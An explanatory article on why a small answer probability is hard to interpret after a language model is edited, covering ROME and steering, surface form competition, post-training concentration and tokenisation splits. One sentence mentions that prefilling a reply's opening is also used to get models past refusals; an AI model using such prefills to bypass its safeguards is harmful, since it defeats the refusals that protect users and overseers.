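# Why a small output probability is hard to interpret after a language model has been edited

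## What do a language model's output probabilities measure, and what does an edit change?

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots use these probabilities to produce their answers one piece at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers set by training on text. Researchers often want to change one particular thing a trained model does, such as correcting an outdated fact or making it flatter users less. To do this, they can edit either some of the weights or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes a text.

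A common way to test an edit is to give the model a prompt and measure the probability of the answer that the edit should produce. Suppose a researcher edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then measures the probability of "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". A high probability means that the edit worked, at least on that prompt. A low probability is harder to interpret, partly because of how a model computes probabilities and partly because of which quantities the edit increases.

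### Tokens, strings and answers

A model processes text as tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. An encoding can represent the same word differently depending on capitals and spaces, as with "red", "Red" and " red" with a space in front. Many models attach the space to the word that follows it, so the token to look up after the Eiffel Tower prompt is " Rome", not "Rome".

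At each position in a text the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. These scores, the logits, can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The division makes the probabilities add up to one, and it also ties every token to all the others. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 4 for " Paris", 2 for " Rome" and 1 for " London". The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If an edit raises the logit of " Rome" to 4, the probabilities become 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. " London" has lost over 40% of its probability although its own logit has not moved. A token can therefore have a low probability because its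 own score is low or because other scores are high.

Many answers are longer than one token. The chain rule gives the probability of such an answer as the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this product to treat a model as a random process that emits one token after another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns " New" a probability of 0.40 after "The Statue of Liberty is in", and then assigns " York" a probability of 0.90 after " New". The probability of " New York" is then 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The remaining 0.04 goes to other continuations of " New", such as " New Jersey". Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and reverse the sign, so that a smaller number means a more probable string. For " New York" this negative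 log-likelihood is 0.916 + 0.105, or about 1.02. Many editing methods minimise this quantity.

The example contains three different probabilities. The token " New" has a probability of 0.40, whatever comes after it. The string " New York" has a probability of 0.36, and no string can be more probable than its first token. The answer New York, in any wording, has a probability above 0.36 because the model may also continue with " NYC" (0.05, say) or " the Big Apple" (0.01), which brings the total to 0.42. " New York City" adds nothing to the sum, since the 0.36 already covers every text that begins with " New York". Each exact way of writing an answer is a surface form, and all the surface forms of one answer make up its answer class. The class probability is their total probability, with nothing counted twice. A model does not output this total, so somebody has to decide which strings mean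 New York and add up their probabilities.

Several token sequences can spell the same word (*How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, 2024), but a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) produces only one of them. The usual calculation multiplies the token probabilities for that sequence alone, so it leaves out the probability of the string's other spellings in tokens.

A program generates text by picking tokens based on the model's probabilities. Under sampling, it draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.03 will start about three in every hundred continuations. Under greedy decoding, it picks the most probable token at every step, so a token with probability 0.03 appears only if every other token has a lower probability. Greedy output shows which token was most probable at each step, but not by how much.

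*Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes three things: how a text tends to continue, what a model should respond to a question, and how likely an answer is to be correct. These can differ even in an ideal model. If a model's task is to give its best guess, it should put nearly all its probability on that guess, even when the guess has only a moderate chance of being right. The Eiffel Tower prompt is an unfinished sentence, and many natural ways to finish it name no city, so a probability of 0.03 on " Rome" does not imply that the model is 3% sure the tower is in Rome. Whether an edited model's probabilities match observed frequencies (its calibration) has to be tested separately.

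Facts that a model gets right can have modest probabilities for the same sort of reason. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) collected 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, named the correct object under greedy decoding, such as "Seattle" for the Space Needle. The correct token was therefore the most probable one every time, but its probability averaged only 27.0%. GPT-2 XL is small and old, and newer models may well give higher probabilities to the facts they know, but this average is a reason not to treat 100% as the normal score for a known fact.

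### What an edit pushes up

Meng and colleagues also introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, a method for writing a new fact into a model's weights. (The name has nothing to do with the city in the example.) They describe a fact by its subject, relation and object, and they treat one weight matrix W, in a middle layer of the network, as a lookup table. A vector k that stands for the subject, the key, retrieves a vector v that holds what the model has stored about it, the value. For the key they average the activations at the last token of the subject's name over 50 short random lead-in texts. To find the new value, an optimiser tries out vectors in that place in the network and adjusts them until the model gives the new object a high probability. A second term in the loss, the quantity that the optimiser tries to make small, penalises changes in what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower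 is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The rest is algebra. The method replaces W by

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

and multiplying this out shows that W′k equals v exactly. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its role is to keep the disturbance to other stored associations as small as possible.

The first term of the optimiser's loss is the negative log-likelihood of one object string, averaged over the lead-in texts. The search runs for at most 25 steps and stops early once the whole loss has fallen to 0.05. Since e to the power of −0.05 is 0.951, an edit that reaches this point has given that string a typical probability of about 95% or more. The loss penalises probability on another wording of the new answer, such as " Roma", as much as probability left on " Paris".

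Later editing methods have mostly kept this kind of target. According to *DOW-KE* (2026), ROME and two later methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, all start by searching for an activation that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the target object. In *KLOD* (2026), an edit request consists of a prompt and one target sequence of tokens. The method is also designed to keep the distribution over all non-target tokens steady while raising the target's probability. The first token of another wording counts as a non-target token, just as " London" does.

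If the optimisation succeeds, a ROME edit should not leave the new object with a probability of only 0.03 on the prompt used for the edit. Meng and colleagues found that on GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the original's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the prompts used for the edits, and by 62.7 points on rephrased prompts. Small probabilities are more likely on prompts that the optimiser never saw, when it ran out of steps, or when the edit did not target the string being measured.

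That last case is common in steering, the other kind of edit. The researcher multiplies a fixed vector v by a strength α and adds it to the activations h at a chosen layer while the model is running, giving h + αv and leaving the weights unchanged. Too small an α has no visible effect, and too large an α makes the text incoherent. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three open models of roughly 2 to 3 billion weights towards 150 concepts, from emojis to personas. Over the strengths they tried, 11% to 23% of attempts gave a coherent answer that showed the concept, depending on the model and method.

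Some steering vectors do have an exact string as their target. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, took a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights and searched, for each of a set of sentences, for the vector that maximised the log-probability of precisely that sentence. With the vector added in the middle layers, greedy decoding reproduced the sentences almost perfectly. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, used an objective of this type on a tiny model, of 3 million weights, that solves number puzzles. One of their puzzles asks for 425 and has the solution (10 × 50) − 75. The expression (50 × 10) − 75 is just as good arithmetically, but a loss computed on one answer sequence rewards only the sequence it contains. (None of the vectors in that study, optimised or not, consistently improved the model's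 reasoning.)

Other steering vectors are made by subtracting activations, without optimising the output. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate" and used the difference between the activations. When they made a vector for weddings the same way, the tokens that gained the most probability were mainly wedding-related, so the effect was spread over many words. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged such differences over many pairs of prompts. Each pair used one multiple-choice question, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows some behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. This let them measure the effect by the probability of the letter matching the behaviour, which rose from 0.57 to 0.83 on questions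 about accepting human correction in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. There is much more room for rewording in free text than in a choice between two letters. A vector made by subtraction also isn't built to raise the probability of any particular string, so anyone who measures the probability of " Rome" after such an edit has chosen that string separately.

### Three models that fit a reading of 0.03

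Suppose that after the edit, the probability of " Rome" following the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" is 0.03. At least three quite different models would give this probability. The numbers in the table are invented. Each column adds up to one and has the same value for " Rome".

| Continuation | Model (a) | Model (b) | Model (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Rome" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Rome in another wording | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
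| No city | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Paris in any wording | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Some other city | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In model (a), the edit has largely succeeded. The answer Rome has a class probability of 0.63, but the string that the researcher looked up accounts for less than a twentieth of that. Such an uneven split would be surprising for a name as short and common as Rome, and how much probability is split this way for real answers is an empirical question.

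Model (b) mostly continues with phrases such as " over two million people", which are acceptable English but don't help test the edit. Few continuations name a city, and Rome and Paris each have a probability of 0.04. The edit may have changed the model considerably, but this prompt is a poor way to find out. A direct question with a one-word answer would be more informative.

Model (c) still puts the tower in Paris nine times out of ten, so on this prompt the edit has failed.

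Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings of Rome would distinguish model (a), with a total of 0.63, from the other two, with 0.04 each. To tell (b) from (c), the researcher also needs the probability of the original answer, Paris, or a sample of what the model writes. The sample needs careful reading, because a search for the two city names would classify nicknames such as "the city of light" for Paris and "the city of seven hills" for Rome as "no city".

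## How do capitals, abbreviations and synonyms divide the probability of one answer?

In model (a) the answer was mostly Rome, but the string " Rome" had only a small part of that answer's probability. Researchers call this surface form competition. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described it in a study of how GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, answer multiple-choice questions. A common way to get such a model's answer is to compute each option's probability as a continuation of the question and pick the most probable option.

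One multiple-choice question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle", and only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense. But a model that can write anything is more likely to write "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which are correct but not on the list. The probability that goes to these answers can't go to "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" may score highest of the four even if the model would nearly always answer with some kind of bath.

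Another question is which nation in North America is the most populous. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 assigns the higher probability to "USA". Replacing "USA" with "U.S. of A." makes "Canada" the more probable option, although "USA" and "U.S. of A." mean the same thing.

Holtzman and colleagues put numbers on a third case, in which the model has to say why a bar closed. The log-probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16 and that of "it was 3:30AM" about −20. With natural logarithms, that makes the second reason some 55 times less probable. They then turned the sentence round and measured how probable "the bar closed" was after each reason. Both values were about −12. The two times explain the closing equally well, so the gap seems to come from how often people write each string. (They aren't quite synonyms, since half past three is a different time from three.)

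### Class probability and form share

Let C be an answer class and f one of its surface forms. In symbols, the class probability is

P(C) = Σ P(f)

The form share of f is the fraction of this total that falls on f, or s(f) = P(f) / P(C). Rearranging gives

P(f) = P(C) × s(f)

The equation separates two reasons for a small output probability. In model (a), 0.03 is 0.63 × 0.048, because the answer is probable but this wording of it is rare. In model (c), 0.03 is 0.04 × 0.75, because the answer itself is improbable, though the model usually words it this way. The difference between P(C) and P(f) is the total probability of the other wordings, which is 0.60 in model (a) and 0.01 in model (c). *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) adds up this difference over all the options of a question to quantify surface form competition, a step towards working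 out when uncounted wordings could reverse a comparison.

The class probability and the form share can also change separately. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a made-up medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same judgement about a patient. The two phrases have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The class probability is 0.60 both times, but the form share of "urgent review" drops from 75% to 33%. A researcher who tracked only that phrase would report that the judgement had become less than half as probable. An edit could shift probability between wordings in the same way, and measuring the probability of a single string would not reveal the shift.

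### What belongs in the sum

Versions of an answer that use different capitals or abbreviations usually belong in the same answer class, but there are exceptions, such as "US" the country and "us" the pronoun. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions "Paris" and "PARIS" as variants that split probability between them, and tries to limit the problem by formatting every prompt in the same way. Spaces and alternative token splits cause separate distortions.

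Synonyms and names in other languages also belong in the class if they answer the prompt. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) treats "umbrella", "Umbrella" and "parasol" as similar answers made of different tokens. " Roma" is the Italian name of the same city, and a model may well use it if the prompt contains some Italian. But a synonym in one sentence can be wrong in another. Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, had a language model judge which words could replace a given word in its sentence. For the noun "safety", the model accepted "protection" in all 25 sentences and "security" in 22. One of the three rejections came after "practice the following sun", since "sun security" is not a phrase people use, but a fixed list of synonyms would have counted "security" there too.

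Some continuations delay the answer. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model might write " the heart of", which could lead to Rome or Paris. This opening is not a wording of either answer, but " the heart of Rome" is a wording of Rome. If the opening has a probability of 0.10 and " Rome" follows it with a probability of 0.70, this adds 0.07 to the class probability of Rome, none of which is counted when only the first token is measured. Chat models often delay their answers. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I believe the answer is A", in which the answer letter comes last.

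Other continuations don't give an answer. Holtzman and colleagues observed that GPT-3 often gives a high probability to generic replies such as "I don't know". Refusals and phrases like " over two million people" after the Eiffel Tower prompt also take probability away from the answers. Because these continuations belong to no answer class, they lower the class probabilities of both Rome and Paris without changing the form shares, and adding more wordings to the list will not recover that probability.

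### Sums that come out too high

The errors so far make an answer look less probable than it is. It is just as easy to make an answer look more probable than it is, especially when a test measures only the first token. The token " New" can begin New Jersey as well as New York, and after a prompt about where somebody went on holiday, much of its probability might belong to New Zealand. Even a complete name can refer to a different place. After "She grew up in the city of", " Rome" may be the start of " Rome, Georgia", a city in the United States. In a multiple-choice test, the letter "A" may be the start of "A possible answer could be C" rather than a choice of option A. Cappelletti and colleagues call this first-token misinterpretation.

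*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) takes four forms of each word (small or capital initial, with or without a space in front), finds the first token of each and adds up the probabilities of the distinct tokens. The paper correctly describes the total as the probability that the next token begins one of those forms. This total is close to the word's probability when the word is a single token, but it can be much too high for a word of several tokens.

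A single first token can begin words with many different meanings. Zheng and Shani sorted about 49,000 words into 9,061 groups of similar meaning and linked a token to a group if it matched or began a word in that group. In the Llama models, "un" is linked to 447 groups and "re" to 471, while the median linked token is linked to 7. The method also connects "care" with "carelessness", because the longer word begins with the shorter one.

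One of their control experiments shows that training can raise the probability of a word's first token without making the whole word more likely. They trained models with a reward for synonyms, but in the control they gave each word the synonyms of an unrelated word. In the smallest Llama model, the control gave the first tokens of nouns, verbs and adjectives about 16% more probability than ordinary training did (comparing geometric means). But on 3,468 words that split into several tokens, both models had an average negative log-likelihood of 7.79 per whole word, because the control model lost on the later tokens what it had gained on the first.

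Double counting can also make the total too high. Here are some invented probabilities for the earlier question about the most populous nation in North America. Each is the probability that a model's reply begins with the given string, whatever follows.

| Reply begins with | Probability | Adds to the class probability |
|---|---|---|
| " United States" | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| " United States of America" | 0.150 | nothing (part of " United States") |
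| " USA" | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| " The United States" | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| " U.S." | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| " U.S. of A." | 0.001 | nothing (part of " U.S.") |
| " America" | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Total | 0.951 | 0.800 |

The whole column adds up to 0.951, which is 0.151 too high because " United States" already covers " United States of America", just as " New York" covered " New York City". The correct total is 0.800. The form share of " United States" is then 0.500 / 0.800, or 62.5%, and that of " U.S. of A." is about 0.125%. If " Canada" has a probability of 0.030 in the same model, it is 30 times as probable as " U.S. of A.", even though the model answers with the United States four times out of five. GPT-3's preference for "Canada" could have arisen in this way.

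There are two ways to avoid double counting. One is to leave out any string that begins with another string on the list, as in the table. The other is to score the end of each answer as well, which is how Dixon defines the probability of a phrase. Suppose the model stops right after " United States" with a probability of 0.33 and right after " United States of America" with a probability of 0.15. No reply can do both, so the two probabilities can be added. The sum is 0.48, less than the 0.50 for " United States" with its end unscored, because the model sometimes continues in another way, such as " United States by a wide margin". Scoring the end misses that reply unless it is listed, while leaving the end unscored includes it but also includes " United States Virgin Islands", a different answer.

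Rescaling can inflate a probability more subtly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* computes the probabilities of groups of answers and then scales them to add up to one. This is reasonable for comparing the groups with each other. However, if the listed answers had a total probability of only 0.04, a string with probability 0.03 would be rescaled to 0.75, and the result would not show the 0.96 that went to other outputs.

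### How much do wordings divide in current models?

Zheng and Shani also provide measurements for ordinary English words, from nine open models with 1 to 8 billion weights in the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. For the sentence about the sun, one of these models gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each before any further training, so looking up only one of them captures at most half of the answer's total probability.

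This even split is not typical. Across several thousand places in educational web pages, the probability of the word the writer had used had a geometric mean between 0.07% and 0.26%, depending on the model. The combined probability of its synonyms had a geometric mean between 0.15% and 0.24%. Dividing the first mean by the second for each model gives a typical ratio of 0.4 to 1.1, which corresponds to a form share of 28% to 53%.

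So a researcher who looked up only the writer's word would typically understate the probability of its meaning by a factor of about two to four. Correcting for this would matter for a reading of 0.30, but it could not bring 0.03 close to 1. The probabilities in these data are small mainly because a sentence can usually continue in many ways that mean something else.

Zheng and Shani kept only positions where the judge had found at least one synonym, which exaggerates the competition for words in general. They also left out synonyms of more than one token, which understates it. The judge had instructions to exclude the names of people, places and organisations, so the results do not show how a model divides the probability of Rome between its wordings. There is probably less competition there, since few places have several names in common use.

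The training objective also affects form shares. Zheng and Shani's main method rewards a whole group of synonyms at certain places in the text. In an additional experiment, they instead put extra weight on the exact word at those places. On text held back from training, the reported averages for the smallest Llama model imply that the typical form share of the exact word rose from about 30% to about 61% with the extra weight, but only to about 37% with the reward for synonyms. The synonyms became more probable in both versions.

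An edit that optimises " Rome" has an objective of the first kind, so we might expect " Rome" to have a high form share afterwards, although this extrapolates from training on some 300,000 words to changing one fact. Competition between forms is a more plausible explanation for a low probability when the edit did not target the string being measured, as with most steering vectors.

### What the prompt and post-training change

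How much probability goes to delayed answers depends on the form of the prompt. Cappelletti and colleagues tested eight chat models of 7 to 14 billion weights on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They scored each option by the probability of its letter as the first token. In a second condition, they started the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and scored the token that came next. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Averaged over all 14 sets, the gain ranged from 1.8 points for one model to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. The models' weights were the same in both conditions, so the low scores without the opening were a poor measure of what the models knew.

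When we write the start of the reply, we measure what the model says after words it might not have chosen. This can hide that an edited model would normally decline to answer or change the subject, and people use the same technique to get models past a refusal. Supplying the opening also doesn't combine the probabilities of " Rome" and " Roma".

Post-training makes the opening of a reply matter more. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through example answers (supervised fine-tuning) followed by training on preferences or rewards. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how this changes the number of ways in which a text can go on. Their measure, the branching factor, is

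B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always chose evenly among 12 tokens would have a branching factor of 12. In Llama models of up to 70 billion weights, post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a reply by as much as ten, from 12 to 1.2. In one series of training stages that they examined, supervised fine-tuning brought it from 4.05 to 2.35 and preference training only to 2.17. For a 13-billion-weight model of another family, preference training had the larger effect. More detail in the prompt did not always narrow the output, and sometimes widened it.

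Yang and colleagues suspect that a few stylistic words cause much of the drop in branching factor in chat models. When they used a small chat model to supply single words wherever a large base model's predictions were uncertain, the base model's branching factor fell as well. Most of the supplied words came early in the reply, where chat models tend to write words like "Sure".

Newer models can be even more extreme. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the first meaningful token of replies to school mathematics problems, usually an opener such as "First", "Let" or "To". The chat version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights gave its most likely opener an average probability of 0.995, compared with 0.974 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.653 for the older Qwen2.5-7B. If an opener with probability 0.995 is not itself an answer, all replies that start directly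 with an answer must share the remaining 0.005. " Rome" could then have a probability of at most 0.005 at the start of the reply, even if the model were certain to name Rome in its next sentence.

Kim and No also forced the models to begin with less probable tokens. The Gemma chat model solved 96.66% of the problems after its most probable token and 96.63% after its twentieth most probable, which had a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The probability of the first token was therefore almost unrelated to the quality of the chat model's answers. In the base version, however, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 55.3%. A short question about a fact may get a direct reply, in which case the probability is concentrated on the answer itself. *My Answer is C* (2024) had already reported a large mismatch between first-token scores and the written answers of chat models, and advised researchers to read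 the text, particularly on sensitive topics where a model might refuse.

You cannot tell from a low branching factor whether a model has settled on one meaning or on one wording. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared replies separately by meaning and by vocabulary for 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. They generated 16 replies to each prompt, over 15 kinds of task. The average distance in meaning between replies fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two post-trained versions. The variety of words and phrases stayed the same or went up. For stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one version, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

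*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found that the more closely a model fits its post-training data, the fewer different meanings it produces. The outputs of larger post-trained models varied less in meaning than those of smaller ones.

Post-training can raise the class probability of a favoured answer while spreading that answer over more wordings, so the probability of any one string could rise or fall. However, Karouzos and colleagues studied whole replies, and the variety of phrases in a story is only a rough guide to how a model divides probability among the forms of a one-word answer. The trend also differed between training stages. The last stage, which used automatically checked rewards, made the wording more uniform on nearly all tasks. A base model and a chat model built from it may therefore have different form shares for the same string, and a probability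 that is normal for a known fact in one may be unusually low or high in the other.

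## How much do spaces and alternative token splits distort the probability of a string?

The calculated probability of an exact string can be wrong for two reasons unrelated to synonyms or abbreviations. A researcher can look up a slightly different string by mistake, usually because of a space. A model can also produce the same characters with different token sequences, and the usual calculation counts only one of them.

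### Different strings and different splits

" Rome" and "Rome" are different strings, because only the first begins with a space. "Rome" and "R" + "ome" are the same string, split into tokens in two ways. A misplaced space can produce either a different string or a different split, so the two problems are easy to confuse. Here are the four combinations for a tokeniser that attaches each space to the word after it, as GPT-2's does.

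| Prompt ends with | Token looked up | Resulting text | What the probability refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | " Rome" | "city of Rome" | The normal text in its normal split |
| "of" | "Rome" | "city ofRome" | A different string, with a space missing |
| "of " | "Rome" | "city of Rome" | The normal text in an unusual split |
| "of " | " Rome" | "city of  Rome" | A different string, with two spaces |

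Only the first row gives the number the researcher wants. However, "Rome" without a space is the normal form at the start of a text or on a new line, where many chat models begin their replies.

### Adding up the splits

Suppose a tokeniser's vocabulary consists of a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. It can then split the string "cab" in four ways: cab, ca+b, c+ab and c+a+b. This toy example comes from *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023), but the probabilities below are invented.

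| Split | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cab | 0.30 | 0.30000 |
| ca + b | 0.02 × 0.10 | 0.00200 |
| c + ab | 0.03 × 0.05 | 0.00150 |
| c + a + b | 0.03 × 0.10 × 0.05 | 0.00015 |
| Total | | 0.30365 |

A program that generates text from this model will print "cab" with a probability of 0.30365, and a reader can't see which tokens it used. So the exact probability of a string S is a sum over all its splits T:

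P(S) = Σ P(T)

There is no risk of double counting here, since the model can write the string in only one split at a time.

A string of n characters can be cut in n − 1 places, so it has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits. " Rome" has at most 16, counting the space as a character. The real number is usually lower because many of the pieces are not in the vocabulary. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) reports that "Hello, world" has 78 splits in GPT-2, out of a possible 2,048. The number still grows exponentially with length, and a paragraph has too many splits to list.

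The tokeniser always splits a given text the same way, and this split is called the canonical tokenisation. Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which cuts the text into bytes (the units in which computers store text, one for each English letter) and then joins neighbouring pieces by following a fixed list of merges in order. This can produce odd-looking splits, such as GPT-2's "T" + "hing" for "Thing", although "Th" and "ing" are both in its vocabulary.

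The model is trained only on canonical splits, but it still gives every other split some probability because the softmax never outputs exactly zero. The product of the canonical split's token probabilities is therefore always a little lower than the probability of the string. In the toy example, the canonical split's share of the string's probability is 98.8%. This share is like a form share, but for token splits instead of wordings.

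### How much probability do the other splits have?

Chirkova and colleagues estimated the full sum with importance sampling. The idea is to draw random splits from a distribution Q that is easy to compute, divide the model's probability for each split by the probability of drawing it, and average the results. The average approaches the right total because

Σ Q(T) × P(T) / Q(T) = Σ P(T)

If Q drew each split exactly in proportion to its probability, a single draw would give the string's total probability. To get close to this, the method cuts the text into blocks that roughly correspond to words, has the language model score up to 128 splits of the first block, draws one in proportion to the scores, and continues with the next block.

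Chirkova and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 (126 million weights) and BLOOM, a multilingual model (1.7 billion weights). They used sequences of about 800 tokens, with 30 random splits for each, taken from Wikipedia articles, tweets, news, White House speeches, computer code and sentences in seven languages. They report that counting all the splits usually changes a text's log-likelihood by 0.5% or less, compared with counting only the canonical one. Of the 16 combinations of model and text, eight have a gap below 0.5% and two are just above it. GPT-2 had the largest gaps, 1.99% on the speeches and 1.56% on tweets. BLOOM's gap reached 1.31% on Basque.

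The gap seems to come largely from a few unusual words. GPT-2 gave the canonical split more than 99.9% of the probability for 90% of the blocks in Wikipedia text, which were common words such as "larger" and "resemble". For 0.7% of blocks, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", the canonical split had less than half. The authors think a model learns less about how to split rare words because it has seldom or never seen them and they have more tokens. Common words often have only one or two tokens in their canonical form, which the model has seen many times.

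A 0.5% gap between the log-probability of a long text and that of its canonical split does not guarantee a small error for one short answer. On Wikipedia, GPT-2's gap was 0.0050 bits per character. If 800 tokens make about 3,200 characters, that adds up to 16 bits, which makes the passage about 65,000 times more probable than its canonical split. The percentage is small only because the log-probability of the whole passage is around 3,500 bits. If the 16 bits were spread evenly, the five characters of " Rome" would account for 0.025 bits, and a measured probability of 0.0300 should be 0.0305. But the bits are spread unevenly. A common name has almost no error, while an answer like "temnospondyls" could be more than twice as probable as its canonical split.

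Chirkova and colleagues checked their estimates by computing the exact sum over all token splits for a few short sentences. For "It's Friday today", splits other than the canonical one added about 0.01% to the probability. For "runspiration from quotes", which contains an invented word, their figures imply that the whole string is about 1.8 times as probable as its canonical split. An error of that size would raise a measured probability of 0.03 to 0.054, so the answer would still be improbable.

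In model (a), the class probability of Rome was 0.63. Other token splits could hide an edit this successful by themselves only if the canonical split had less than 5% of the string's probability. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a case this extreme in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. For a passage about the actor Robert Boulter, the canonical split had only 2.7% of GPT-2's probability and ranked fourth. The passage is two sentences long and has unusual formatting, such as a space before each full stop and "@-@" in place of a hyphen. The higher-ranked splits differ from the canonical one mainly in how they divide these spaces, symbols and line breaks. A one-word answer has far fewer places where splits can differ.

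The same study estimated how often a model writing a complete text without a prompt uses canonical splits throughout. The reported results imply rates of roughly 35% to 57% for three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights. These rates can be reconciled with Chirkova and colleagues, because non-canonical splits can be rare for any given word and still occur in most long texts. A single one makes the whole text non-canonical. If each position in a 300-token text had a 1 in 300 chance of a non-canonical split, only about 37% of such texts would be canonical throughout. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes the literature as divided on whether non-canonical splits matter.

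Vieira and colleagues (2024) report a result that is harder to reconcile with a small gap. They compared the canonical calculation with an approximate sum over splits for four models of 1 to 14 billion weights. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, the sum reduced the number of bits needed to predict each byte of text from 0.66 to 0.53, or by about 19%, and the other models had similar reductions. They tested only the first 4,000 bytes of the Wikipedia collection that contains the passage about Boulter. The estimates by Chirkova and colleagues could also be somewhat low, since their method never draws a token that runs from one block into the next. Neither limitation obviously explains such a large difference between the two studies.

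One remedy is to add up the probabilities of the splits, as above. Vieira and colleagues (2025) instead propose treating non-canonical splits as mistakes, setting their probability to zero and scaling up the rest. Doing this for whole texts multiplies the probability of every canonical text by the same number, so comparisons between texts stay the same. For testing an edit, the sum seems more appropriate because it gives the probability that a user will see the answer when the model runs normally.

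### Has the word ended?

The errors from alternative splits make a string look too improbable. Tokenisers that attach the space to the next word cause the opposite error, making a word look too probable even if every split is canonical. When a model with such a tokeniser outputs " mark", the word may be finished, or the next token may be "er" and turn it into "marker". The probability of " mark" therefore includes the probabilities of "marker" and every other word that begins with the same token. The overcounting with " New" is a larger case of the same error.

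*How to Compute the Probability of a Word* derives a correction. Let c be the tokens of the context, let w be the tokens of the word, and let B be the set of tokens that can start a new word, together with the signal that ends the text. The probability that a text begins with the context, with its last word complete, is

P(c) × Σ P(b | c)

where the sum runs over all b in B. The probability that it begins with the context followed by the complete word is

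P(c) × P(w | c) × Σ P(b | c, w)

Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of the word in its context:

p(word | context) = P(w | c) × Σ P(b | c, w) / Σ P(b | c)

Suppose that after "She saw the", a model gives the token " mark" a probability of 0.010 and gives all tokens that start a new word a total of 0.99. After " mark", it gives 0.70 to tokens that start a new word and 0.30 to endings such as "er" and "ed". The corrected probability of the word "mark" is 0.010 × 0.70 / 0.99 = 0.0071, so the uncorrected number was over 40% too high.

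Over a whole text, nearly all of these corrections cancel, because the numerator for one word is the denominator for the next. The mistake is easy to miss because the total is almost the same and only the division of probability between neighbouring words is wrong. The paper found the mistake in many recent linguistic studies. It also repeated two analyses with the correction, one on how long people take to read a word and one on why some words are longer than others. The numbers changed slightly, but the conclusions did not.

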